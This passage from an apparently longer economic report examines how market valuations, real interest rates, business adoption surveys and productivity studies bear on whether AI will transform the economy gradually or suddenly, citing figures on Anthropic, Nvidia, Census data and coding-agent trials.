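Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so any of these growth rates would be a sharp slowdown. It would be harder to keep growing for a decade and earn large profits while rivals sell similar models. But even the most demanding case, $1.75 trillion of revenue, would be about 1 percent of gross world product by then, so an investor could pay $97 a share without expecting AGI.

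The price doesn't show that investors rule out AGI, either, because it averages over many possible futures. A 10 percent chance that Anthropic is worth $17.5 trillion and a 90 percent chance that it is worth nothing also average to $1.75 trillion. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) warns that an analyst who assumes a single growth rate hides these probabilities in "one opaque number".

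Investors may also buy AI shares for reasons that have little to do with expected profit. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written almost entirely by AI agents, models people who buy the shares as insurance against AI taking away their income. In this model, part of the share price reflects people's fear of losing income to AI.

### Profits already earned

Nvidia has already earned large profits. Its annual reports show that net profit rose from about $10 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022 to about $120 billion in the year that ended in January 2026. On the day of Anthropic's debut, investors valued Nvidia at $3.6 trillion, or 30 times its profit for that latter year. They valued Anthropic, which had just reported a quarterly operating loss, at 26 times its annualized revenue.

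Most of Nvidia's valuation is also a forecast, though the company has a record of profit. But many of its customers buy chips in the hope of future AI revenue, so Nvidia's past profits depend partly on their forecasts.

Valuations of private companies such as OpenAI are even less certain. Investors in private funding rounds usually get contractual protections that ordinary shareholders lack, which raises the headline valuation. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* estimates that these valuations are on average about 48 percent above the fair value of ordinary shares.

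### The falls of autumn 2026

The forecast can change within days. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent and ended about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. US share indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic's shares began trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

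Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45 percent above that price, according to Fortune. Based on the higher share count, the company's value rose from under $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion. Its sales can't have changed nearly as much in that time.

Small changes in assumptions can cause swings of this size. With the $175 billion profit in the table, raising the discount rate from 8 to 9 percent cuts Anthropic's value by 23 percent. In February 2026, share prices fell after the research firm Citrini published a fictional memo from 2028 about AI destroying white-collar jobs. The host of the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) said the link was only alleged. Soto and colleagues contrast the sensitivity of share prices to stories about AI with the data on output and jobs, which showed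 little broad change by mid-2026.

### Tesla, Bitcoin and steel

In 2021 Christiano expected soaring valuations to matter because they would pay for AI research. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant valuations higher than Tesla's or Bitcoin's, and pointed out that both had soared without much effect on housing or steel production.

Valuations have passed that mark. Tesla and Bitcoin were each worth less than $1 trillion at the time, and Anthropic alone is now worth more than either was. High valuations have also funded real spending. The $81 billion offering would cover about two years of Anthropic's spending on computing at its third-quarter rate. But the offering is less than 0.1 percent of gross world product, and Christiano had predicted a significant share.

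Yudkowsky was right that share prices can rise sharply while construction doesn't, and US housing investment has been falling. But this doesn't count against Christiano, who replied in their discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano) that steel production would probably stay flat, or even fall as manufacturers switched capacity to computers. The comparison with Bitcoin is weaker now that customers pay AI developers over $100 billion a year.

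### Christiano's prediction about Nvidia

Christiano predicted that Nvidia's shares would lag those of other AI-exposed companies as competitors reduced its markup. When Yudkowsky asked him to name the other companies in advance, he offered TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, though he agreed it was not very exposed to AI.

Over the next year he was narrowly right, because Nvidia's shares fell by about 40 percent and TSMC's by about a third. After that he was badly wrong, as Nvidia's shares rose about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times from September 2021 to the end of 2025. Nvidia then lost roughly a fifth of its value by November 2026, but it was still worth more than six times as much as in September 2021, while Microsoft had not doubled.

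Nvidia's markup did not shrink either. The company kept about 65 percent of its revenue after production costs in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, and about 71 percent four years later. His expectation that buyers would eventually move away from GPUs has partly come true, since Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips and Anthropic uses chips from both companies.

The mistake matters for the wider argument because one of Christiano's reasons for expecting a gradual takeoff is the same idea, that a lead won't last once enough money is at stake. Nvidia kept its lead for years while its annual profit grew about twelvefold. That is only one company, but it shows that heavy investment doesn't always let competitors catch up quickly.

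### What interest rates would show

In early 2023, the researchers Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that share prices are a poor measure of whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone, so their prices can't reveal fear of extinction. Even if AI went well, higher interest rates could push share prices down.

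They proposed looking at *real interest rates* instead, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings. In the simplest model,

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

where *r* is now the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, including because they might die, *g* is the growth rate, and *σ* is how strongly they want to keep their consumption even over time. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *σ* at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. The US 30-year real rate was only 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly mistaken.

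The interest-rate test is about when AI will transform the economy. Chow and colleagues note that its logic is the same whether takeoff is slow or fast, so it can't settle the dispute between gradualists and their critics.

It is also better at ruling out confidence than at ruling out a modest chance. Suppose there is a probability *p* that within 30 years people will be either dead or so rich that a bond payment is worth almost nothing to them. Investors then value a 30-year bond almost entirely for the futures in which this doesn't happen, and the same model gives

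30-year real rate = 3% − ln(1 − *p*)/30

A 10 percent chance raises the rate only from 3 percent to about 3.4 percent, while an even chance raises it to 5.3 percent.

### Objections to the interest-rate argument

The simple model treats everyone alike. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If the gains go mostly to people who own risky assets, others may save more in safe bonds because they expect to become poorer. Chow and colleagues had answered a similar objection by arguing that wealthy investors have the most influence on prices, and that growth of 30 percent would have to benefit nearly everyone. Maresca had earlier found the opposite effect in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025).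 In that model, households compete for wealth before AI arrives because it will determine their share of AI labor, and this pushes rates up.

Some kinds of growth could also encourage saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". If AI made it possible to buy a cure for aging in 2040, for example, many people would save for it now.

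Some direct evidence shows that investors react to AI news, but in an unexpected direction. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Average yields (the annual returns on the bonds) fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. In the simplest model, this means investors had either lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or come to think an extreme outcome less likely.

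Another explanation is that AI makes government debt safer. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, note that faster growth raises US tax revenue far more than it raises spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the debt's value by $1.3 trillion. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of models that anyone can download. So investors seem to take AI seriously, but nobody can yet tell from bond yields what they expect it to do.

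### How rates have moved since

| | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| March 31, 2026 | – | 2.75% |
| August 20, 2026 | – | 3.02% |
| November 6, 2026 | 2.63% | – |
| November 16, 2026 | 2.92% | – |
| December 2, 2026 | 2.91% | – |

The August figure comes from *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026). Kotok writes that investors had not seen such a rate in 25 years. The later figures come from two 2026 EconoTimes articles, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* and *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*.

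The 30-year rate rose by about 1.4 points between the end of 2022 and August 2026. If AI were the only cause, then under the simple model investors might be sure that growth will be 1.4 points faster, or they might see about a one-in-three chance of transformation or extinction within 30 years. Halperin said in March 2026 that rates were still within their historical range and far from matching what many people in San Francisco expect from AI. He thought a surge like the dot-com boom was quite plausible without explosive growth.

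AI probably explains only a small part of the recent rise in long-term yields. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of it to AI, mostly through expectations of faster growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They blamed inflation and government deficits for most of the rest, although Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) finds that the rise in 10-year yields between February and September 2026 was mostly in real rates. The Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, partly blamed borrowing by AI companies, according to Roytburg's *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (2026). Such borrowing can raise rates even if nobody expects AI to transform the economy.

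Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, doubts that AI has done much to raise long-term yields, because they barely moved when AI shares fell in early November. He blames US deficits instead. But US deficits alone can't easily explain why real rates also reached their highest level in more than a decade in other major economies, as Robertson (2026) reported in August in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. Governments elsewhere were also borrowing heavily, though.

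## How many firms use AI, and how intensively?

By the Census Bureau's count, about a quarter of US businesses used AI in autumn 2026, but most use is light. Americans used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, in about 6 percent of their working hours in spring 2026, and the typical business that pays for AI spends less than $16 a month per employee. The gradualist argument depends on how much work AI does before AGI, so hours and spending matter more than the number of firms that use AI.

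### The latest adoption rates

The Census Bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys one group every two weeks. Since September 2023 it has asked businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent at first to about 10 percent by late 2025, when the Bureau broadened the question. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share answering yes to the broader question rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 25 percent a year later.

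Payment records give a higher figure. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and pays bills, found that 55.9 percent of its business customers paid for AI in September 2026, 12 percentage points more than a year earlier. Its data cover more than 85,000 American firms but miss free tools. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample, and firms that choose a newer payments platform may also be quicker to buy AI.

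In the second quarter of 2026, 45.2 percent of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 2026). In a February 2026 Gallup poll, 50 percent of U.S. workers said they used AI of any kind (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026).

Surveys of executives give the highest estimates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites an Atlanta Fed survey of executives in which US firms that use AI employed 78 percent of the labor force. In Canada, by contrast, 52.7 percent of businesses have no plans to use AI, although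 the share that do has more than doubled since 2024 (Friesen, 2026, *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story*).

| Source | Who counts as a user | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | Oct–Nov 2026 | 25% |
| Bick and colleagues | US workers who use generative AI for their jobs | Second quarter of 2026 | 45% |
| Gallup | US employees who use any AI at work | Feb 2026 | 50% |
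| Ramp | Ramp customers that paid for AI that month | Sept 2026 | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that use AI, according to executives | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 69% |
| Atlanta Fed | US workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | Nov 2025 | 78% |

### Why the rates differ so much

One reason is that some surveys count firms and others weight them by number of employees. Nearly all American firms are small, but more than half of employees work for large ones, which use AI more. The table combines Allen's figures on firm size with the Census Bureau's adoption rates for October 2026, which *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison 2026) charts by firm size.

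| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

About 23 percent of firms use AI, or about 34 percent when firms are weighted by their number of jobs.

Allen thought the gaps between the surveys were probably due mainly to differences in whom they sample and count. A later Census Bureau paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), suggests that weighting firms by size explains only a small part of the gaps. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI, and these firms had 32 percent of the jobs. The Atlanta Fed's figure for November was 78 percent, so weighting by jobs closes 14 points of a 60-point gap.

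Measured AI use also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", and the rate among manufacturers rose by 159 percent. In September 2025, before the change, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the older series that seemed to show AI use declining among large companies, with about 12 percent using it. A year later, under the broader wording, about 40 percent of large companies reported using AI.

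The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The adoption rate barely changed (24.6 percent, then 24.2 percent, then 25 percent). But 13.9 percent of businesses now say they don't know whether they use AI, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), compared with 10 or 11 percent in late 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

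The Census figures probably miss a lot of AI use, because the person who fills in a company's form may not know what its employees do. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms whose workers use AI for at least one task had 41 percent of the jobs. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers also told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their jobs. Both figures could be right only if practically everyone at those firms used it. The Census survey leaves out government employees and self-employed people, but that can explain only part of the mismatch.

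Bick and colleagues could instead have overestimated use, since they recruit people online and pay them. But Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) note in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that their figure for ChatGPT use was close to the one from a survey that picked addresses at random and included people without internet access. Gallup's figure is even higher.

The worker surveys differ much less on how many workers use AI frequently than on how many use it at all. Allen reports that 12 percent of workers used generative AI every day in November 2025, and Gallup found that 13 percent used AI daily three months later. The reason may be that people disagree about whether asking a chatbot an occasional question counts as using AI for work, which doesn't affect how daily users answer.

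### Differences between industries

| Industry | Ramp customers paying for AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Information, including software | 79.9% |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% |
| Manufacturing | 60.9% |
| Retail | 49.9% |
| Construction | 43.2% |
| Health care | 42.5% |
| Accommodation and food | 33.0% |

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that AI adoption varies much more by industry than by firm size in Ramp's data. The gap in adoption between software and restaurants is 47 percentage points, while large businesses, at 65.7 percent, are only 16 points ahead of small ones. The effects of size and industry also combine. In the Census data, adoption reaches 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, finance and professional services (which include law, accounting and consulting).

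Health care ranks near the bottom in Ramp's data but slightly above average in the Census Bureau's, with 27.6 percent of firms using AI in early October 2026. This may be partly because clinics get AI inside software they already buy, such as a records system, and Ramp doesn't count that software as AI spending. Within health care, nursing homes and other residential facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

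### Hours and spending

In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week, and it had assisted 6.3 percent of all work hours, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. If these users work average hours, they use AI for about 16 percent of their work time, or roughly six and a half hours of a 40-hour week. The same calculation gives a little under 15 percent for the third quarter of 2024, so most of the growth in assisted hours has come from new users rather than heavier use by each user.

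AI may do only a small part of the work in an assisted hour, such as improving an opening paragraph. Executives use AI less, averaging 1.5 hours a week in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing.

Spending varies far more than hours. Ramp's median paying customer spent $15.70 per employee in September 2026, less than the usual $20 a month for a basic chatbot subscription. The top 10 percent of paying customers typically spent $813 per employee, and the top 1 percent typically spent $9,568, about 600 times the median. At that rate, a firm would spend around $115,000 a year per employee, more than most Americans earn. Some of these firms may be small start-ups that build AI into their own products, in which case much of their spending pays for their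 customers' use.

A count of adopters gives all these firms equal weight, but one of the heaviest spenders can pay more for AI than hundreds of typical firms of the same size. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this, with fewer than 12,000 customers supplying about three-quarters of revenue. Because spending is concentrated, AI revenue can grow quickly even if hardly any new firms adopt AI.

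Spending is an imperfect measure of use when prices are falling. AI developers charge many businesses by the *token*, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. Among firms that track their tokens through Ramp, token use rose by 37 percent between late September and late October 2026, but spending rose by 9 percent.

In *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, Ramp says it has started to measure how intensively businesses use AI because the share using it is "rapidly approaching 100%". Its own data don't quite support this, since at the past year's pace it would take more than three and a half years for all its customers to be paying for AI. But Ramp is right that intensity is now more useful to measure than the share of businesses using AI.

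### Compared with personal computers and the internet

Generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. Bick, Blandin and Deming compared how many people used each technology a few years after it reached the mass market. Nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. About 20 percent used the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and about the same share used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its model in 1981.

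Bick and colleagues found in 2024 that generative AI was spreading at work only about as fast as the personal computer had, but its adoption is now ahead of the PC's at the same stage. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, according to government surveys that the economists David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger analyzed in 1998. Generative AI reached 41 percent of workers in three years. Computers took until about 1993 to reach 47 percent, close to generative AI's share in mid-2026.

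The comparison depends on the starting dates, since people could buy personal computers before 1981 and use language models before ChatGPT. It also favors AI, because an employer in 1984 had to pay thousands of dollars for each computer and teach people to use it, while a chatbot runs on computers and internet connections that most offices already have. A firm that had paid that much also had more reason to use the computer heavily. The share of people using each technology therefore shows that AI was easier to start using, but not that it has changed work faster.

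### Adoption rates as evidence of friction

The speed of adoption counts against the idea that regulation and bureaucracy keep most people from using AI at all. Workers can use a chatbot without anyone's approval, and some do so without telling their employers. But occasional help with an email doesn't change how whole industries work, which was the main subject of Yudkowsky's argument.

Firms may use AI lightly because it is easy to access but hard to integrate. An insurance clerk can paste a customer's letter into a chatbot and get a draft reply within seconds. But to have AI settle the claim, the insurer would have to connect it to policy records and payment systems, decide which claims need a human check, and reorganize the clerks' jobs. Soto and colleagues call such integration "often costly" and note that nobody can observe the cost directly. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr compares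 AI to electricity in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026). Factories gained fully from electricity only after their owners had redesigned them, which took decades.

Low use may also mean that AI isn't worth much to a firm. A restaurant needs people to cook and carry plates, so it has little use for a language model, and its owner would report no AI use to the Census Bureau even if AI were free and easy to install. The Canadian businesses with no plans to use AI may include many like this. An adoption rate doesn't distinguish them from firms that would gain a lot from AI but can't get it to work.

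Bick and colleagues asked workers which of the ten main tasks in their occupation they performed, and which of those they did with generative AI. Workers used AI across a wide range of tasks, but no more than 70 percent used it for any single task, a pattern the researchers call "widespread but shallow". AI should be worth about the same to people who do the same work, so its usefulness for a task can't fully explain why some use it and others don't.

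Bick and colleagues suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, which people make for a task where the benefit is obvious before trying AI on others. In their data, experienced users use AI for more tasks, and workers whose jobs include a task where AI is popular are more likely to use it for their other tasks. If they are right, part of the friction will fade as people gain experience, without any change in the law or in AI itself. But enthusiasts may start earlier and use AI for more things, which would produce much the same pattern.

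TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compares firms' forecasts of their own AI use with their actual use six months later. The forecasts from the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share of firms using AI would rise by more than 25 percent, but it rose by only 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21 percent were. So businesses as a group no longer seem to run into unforeseen obstacles. They may still face obstacles they know about, because a firm that expects integration to take two years won't plan to be using AI in six months.

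## What does AI change for the workers and firms that use it?

AI often saves people a lot of time on individual tasks, but firms have so far gained much less. Early studies in customer support, writing and coding found productivity gains of 14 percent or more. Yet two years after ChatGPT came out, Danish workers who used chatbots showed no measurable change in pay or hours compared with similar workers who didn't. Programming has changed the most. AI agents have raised programmers' output, though the amount of finished software has grown far less than the amount of code.

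### Early trials

In one of the first large studies, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), agents with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more issues per hour, and the least experienced agents gained the most.

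Other researchers ran *randomized trials*, in which chance decides who gets the tool, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the tool. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let half use ChatGPT. That half took about 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work higher.

In an early coding trial, programmers with AI built a simple web server in 56 percent less time. But most programming is nothing like this, and the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Programmers gained less in their real jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines randomized trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867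 developers in total. Those who used a tool that suggested code as they typed completed 26 percent more tasks, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent.

### When AI slowed programmers down

In early 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI on. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

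The trial had so few developers that the true slowdown could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. It also tested AI where it had the least to offer, with developers who knew their code thoroughly and had to meet strict standards. But the gap between what the developers believed and what happened matters beyond this trial, because many studies rely on workers' own estimates of the time they save.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less, though neither result rules out zero effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates that AI saved the whole group 6 percent of their time, and 5 to 25 percent for particular kinds of tasks and developers.

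These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 but can't tell by how much.

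Workers' own estimates are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported median increases of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less. For example, a researcher might have AI build an elaborate dashboard that the project hardly needs. Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates. METR also looked at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold. It could check the published work of two, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

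### Coding agents at Microsoft

The best recent evidence on coding agents comes from Microsoft, which gave its engineers Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) counts *merged pull requests*, which are changes to a program that colleagues have reviewed and accepted. It uses the records of engineers who never tried either agent to predict how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without one. The adopters merged 24 percent more than predicted, with an uncertainty range of 14.5 to 33.7 percent.

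The gain showed no clear sign of fading over four months. It also came on top of any gain from older AI tools, because the engineers had used Copilot in their code editors for years. But the engineers chose whether to adopt an agent, so those with a busy spring ahead may have been quicker to start. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran the same analysis on a date before the rollout and found no effect, so a long-standing difference between the groups is less likely to explain the gain. They also acknowledge that counting pull requests overstates the output of people who split their work into small pieces, and that they work for a company that sells these tools.

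A randomized trial could settle some of these doubts. Bennett and colleagues registered one in August 2026, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, but have not posted results. It assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian technology company to no AI, weaker AI or stronger AI for a day of programming. The trial excluded any task that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt, so it will show how much AI helps with harder work but may understate AI's value for programming as a whole.

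### An AI agent in customer service

In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 support workers on its shopping site Taobao either to handle every customer chat themselves or to supervise an AI agent that handled some of the standard ones itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that chats suitable for AI became 16.8 percent shorter, but these were only 5.8 percent of all chats. Across all chats, average length fell 3.2 percent.

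Much of that small gain came from chats in which the AI took no part. These became 1.8 percent shorter, apparently because workers had fewer customers to handle at once and could concentrate better on each. If both kinds of chat were equally long, this reduction contributed more to the gain than the AI's own chats did. Chat length is an imperfect measure of saved labor, since a worker may spend very little time on a chat that the AI handles alone.

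| What happened in the AI's chats | Share of them | Length compared with a human-only chat |
|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter |
| Worker chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer |
| Software flagged a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44% | 19% longer |
| Software flagged an upset customer | 9% | 41% longer |

The AI saved a lot of time when it succeeded, but when it failed, the chat took longer than if a person had handled it from the start. Customers also rated the chats suitable for AI 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale. They were no more likely to contact Alibaba again about the same problem, so they may have disliked the AI's manner more than its solutions.

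### How old these results are

| Study | When people used the AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Before ChatGPT | 14% more issues resolved per hour |
| Noy and Zhang | Early 2023 | 40% less time |
| Wang and colleagues | August 2024 | Chats 3% shorter overall |
| Becker and colleagues | February–June 2025 | 19% more time |
| METR's second trial | From August 2025 | 4–18% less time, uncertain |
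| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | January–April 2026 | 24% more merged pull requests |

The studies through August 2024 predate today's coding agents, and even the Microsoft study ended before the models on sale in late 2026 came out. METR's still widely quoted 19 percent slowdown was measured with models that are now several generations old.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release in 2025. The tool's effect on their output was roughly stable through the summer and autumn, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November. The older trials are therefore a poor guide to what AI can do for a programmer now, but they are still useful for showing how programmers spend their time, because people still have to check much of what AI produces.

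### From a task to a firm

Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week and spends 8 of them writing reports. AI cuts the writing time by 40 percent, but the analyst then has to check its figures and fix its mistakes.

| | Hours per week | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reports without AI | 8.0 | 20% |
| Writing reports with AI | 4.8 | 12% |
| Time saved before checking | 3.2 | 8% |
| Checking and corrections | 1.2 | 3% |
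| Net time saved | 2.0 | 5% |

In general,

net saving = *s* × (*t* − *c*)

where *s* is the task's share of working time, *t* is the fraction of the task's time that AI saves, and *c* is the fraction that checking adds. Here that is 0.20 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.05. If *c* is larger than *t*, AI slows people down, as it did in METR's first trial.

If half of the firm's staff do similar work, the firm saves an average of 2.5 percent of working time. If only half of the freed time goes to something useful, the firm gains a little over 1 percent. It also has to pay for the AI, which is cheap for most firms, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a Fortune report about a Meta employee whose AI use in 30 days could have cost the company more than $1.4 million.

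Even if AI wrote the reports instantly and perfectly, the analyst would save only 20 percent of the week and could produce at most 25 percent more. Automating half of the job would double the analyst's output, and automating 90 percent would multiply it by ten. The gains grow much faster as AI takes over the last parts of a job. This fits Yudkowsky's view that early systems can have little impact, and also Christiano's, since AI that did half of everyone's work would already transform the economy.

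Workers sometimes can't easily use the time AI saves them because the next step, which economists call a *weak link*, holds up the work. Demirer and colleagues studied weak links in software using data on more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for a developer who adopts all three generations of tools, from code suggestions to agents that work alone.

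| Measure | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

AI wrote far more code, but people still had to decide what to build, review it and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25. (An elasticity of zero would mean that neither is any use without a fixed amount of the other.) If the two have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, then

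output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of code and *H* is the human effort that follows, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. An infinite amount of code raises it by only 26 percent, unless people also put more effort into the later steps.

The size of the effects in the table is less certain than the pattern. The effects are averages of each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 100. Working alongside an agent raised commits by 217 percent among the least active developers and 62 percent among the most active. The data also leave out most software that companies build for their own use.

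Some of the extra software may not be worth much. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. Reviewing AI's code can also become a burden. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes Faros AI's records on 22,000 developers; the company sells software for managing engineering teams. By May 2026, review times and bugs per developer had grown several times faster than the developers' output.

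Firms can avoid some weak links by redesigning how they work, as factory owners did for electricity. *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026) gives the example of lenders that haven't. They use AI to review the documents in a loan application and to check the final version, which saves time and money but leaves the process the same.

### What company and payroll records show

The best data on pay and hours come from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. It linked their answers to government records and compared how earnings and hours had changed for users and non-users since ChatGPT came out. On average, using a chatbot had changed neither, and the study ruled out effects larger than 2 percent. Even people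 who used chatbots every day, or reported large benefits, earned no more as a result.

Small time savings are part of the explanation. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average saving at 3 percent, close to the net saving in the analyst example, and found that little of the gain reached workers' pay. In the later version of the study, 85 percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work, which would leave their hours unchanged even if they got more done. The researchers had no company accounts after 2022, so they couldn't tell whether the firms produced more.

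In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which ended in January 2026, executives at more than 80 percent of firms said AI had affected neither their firm's employment nor its productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. These numbers are small, but like the Danish data they mostly reflect chatbots, and agents have spread quickly since then.

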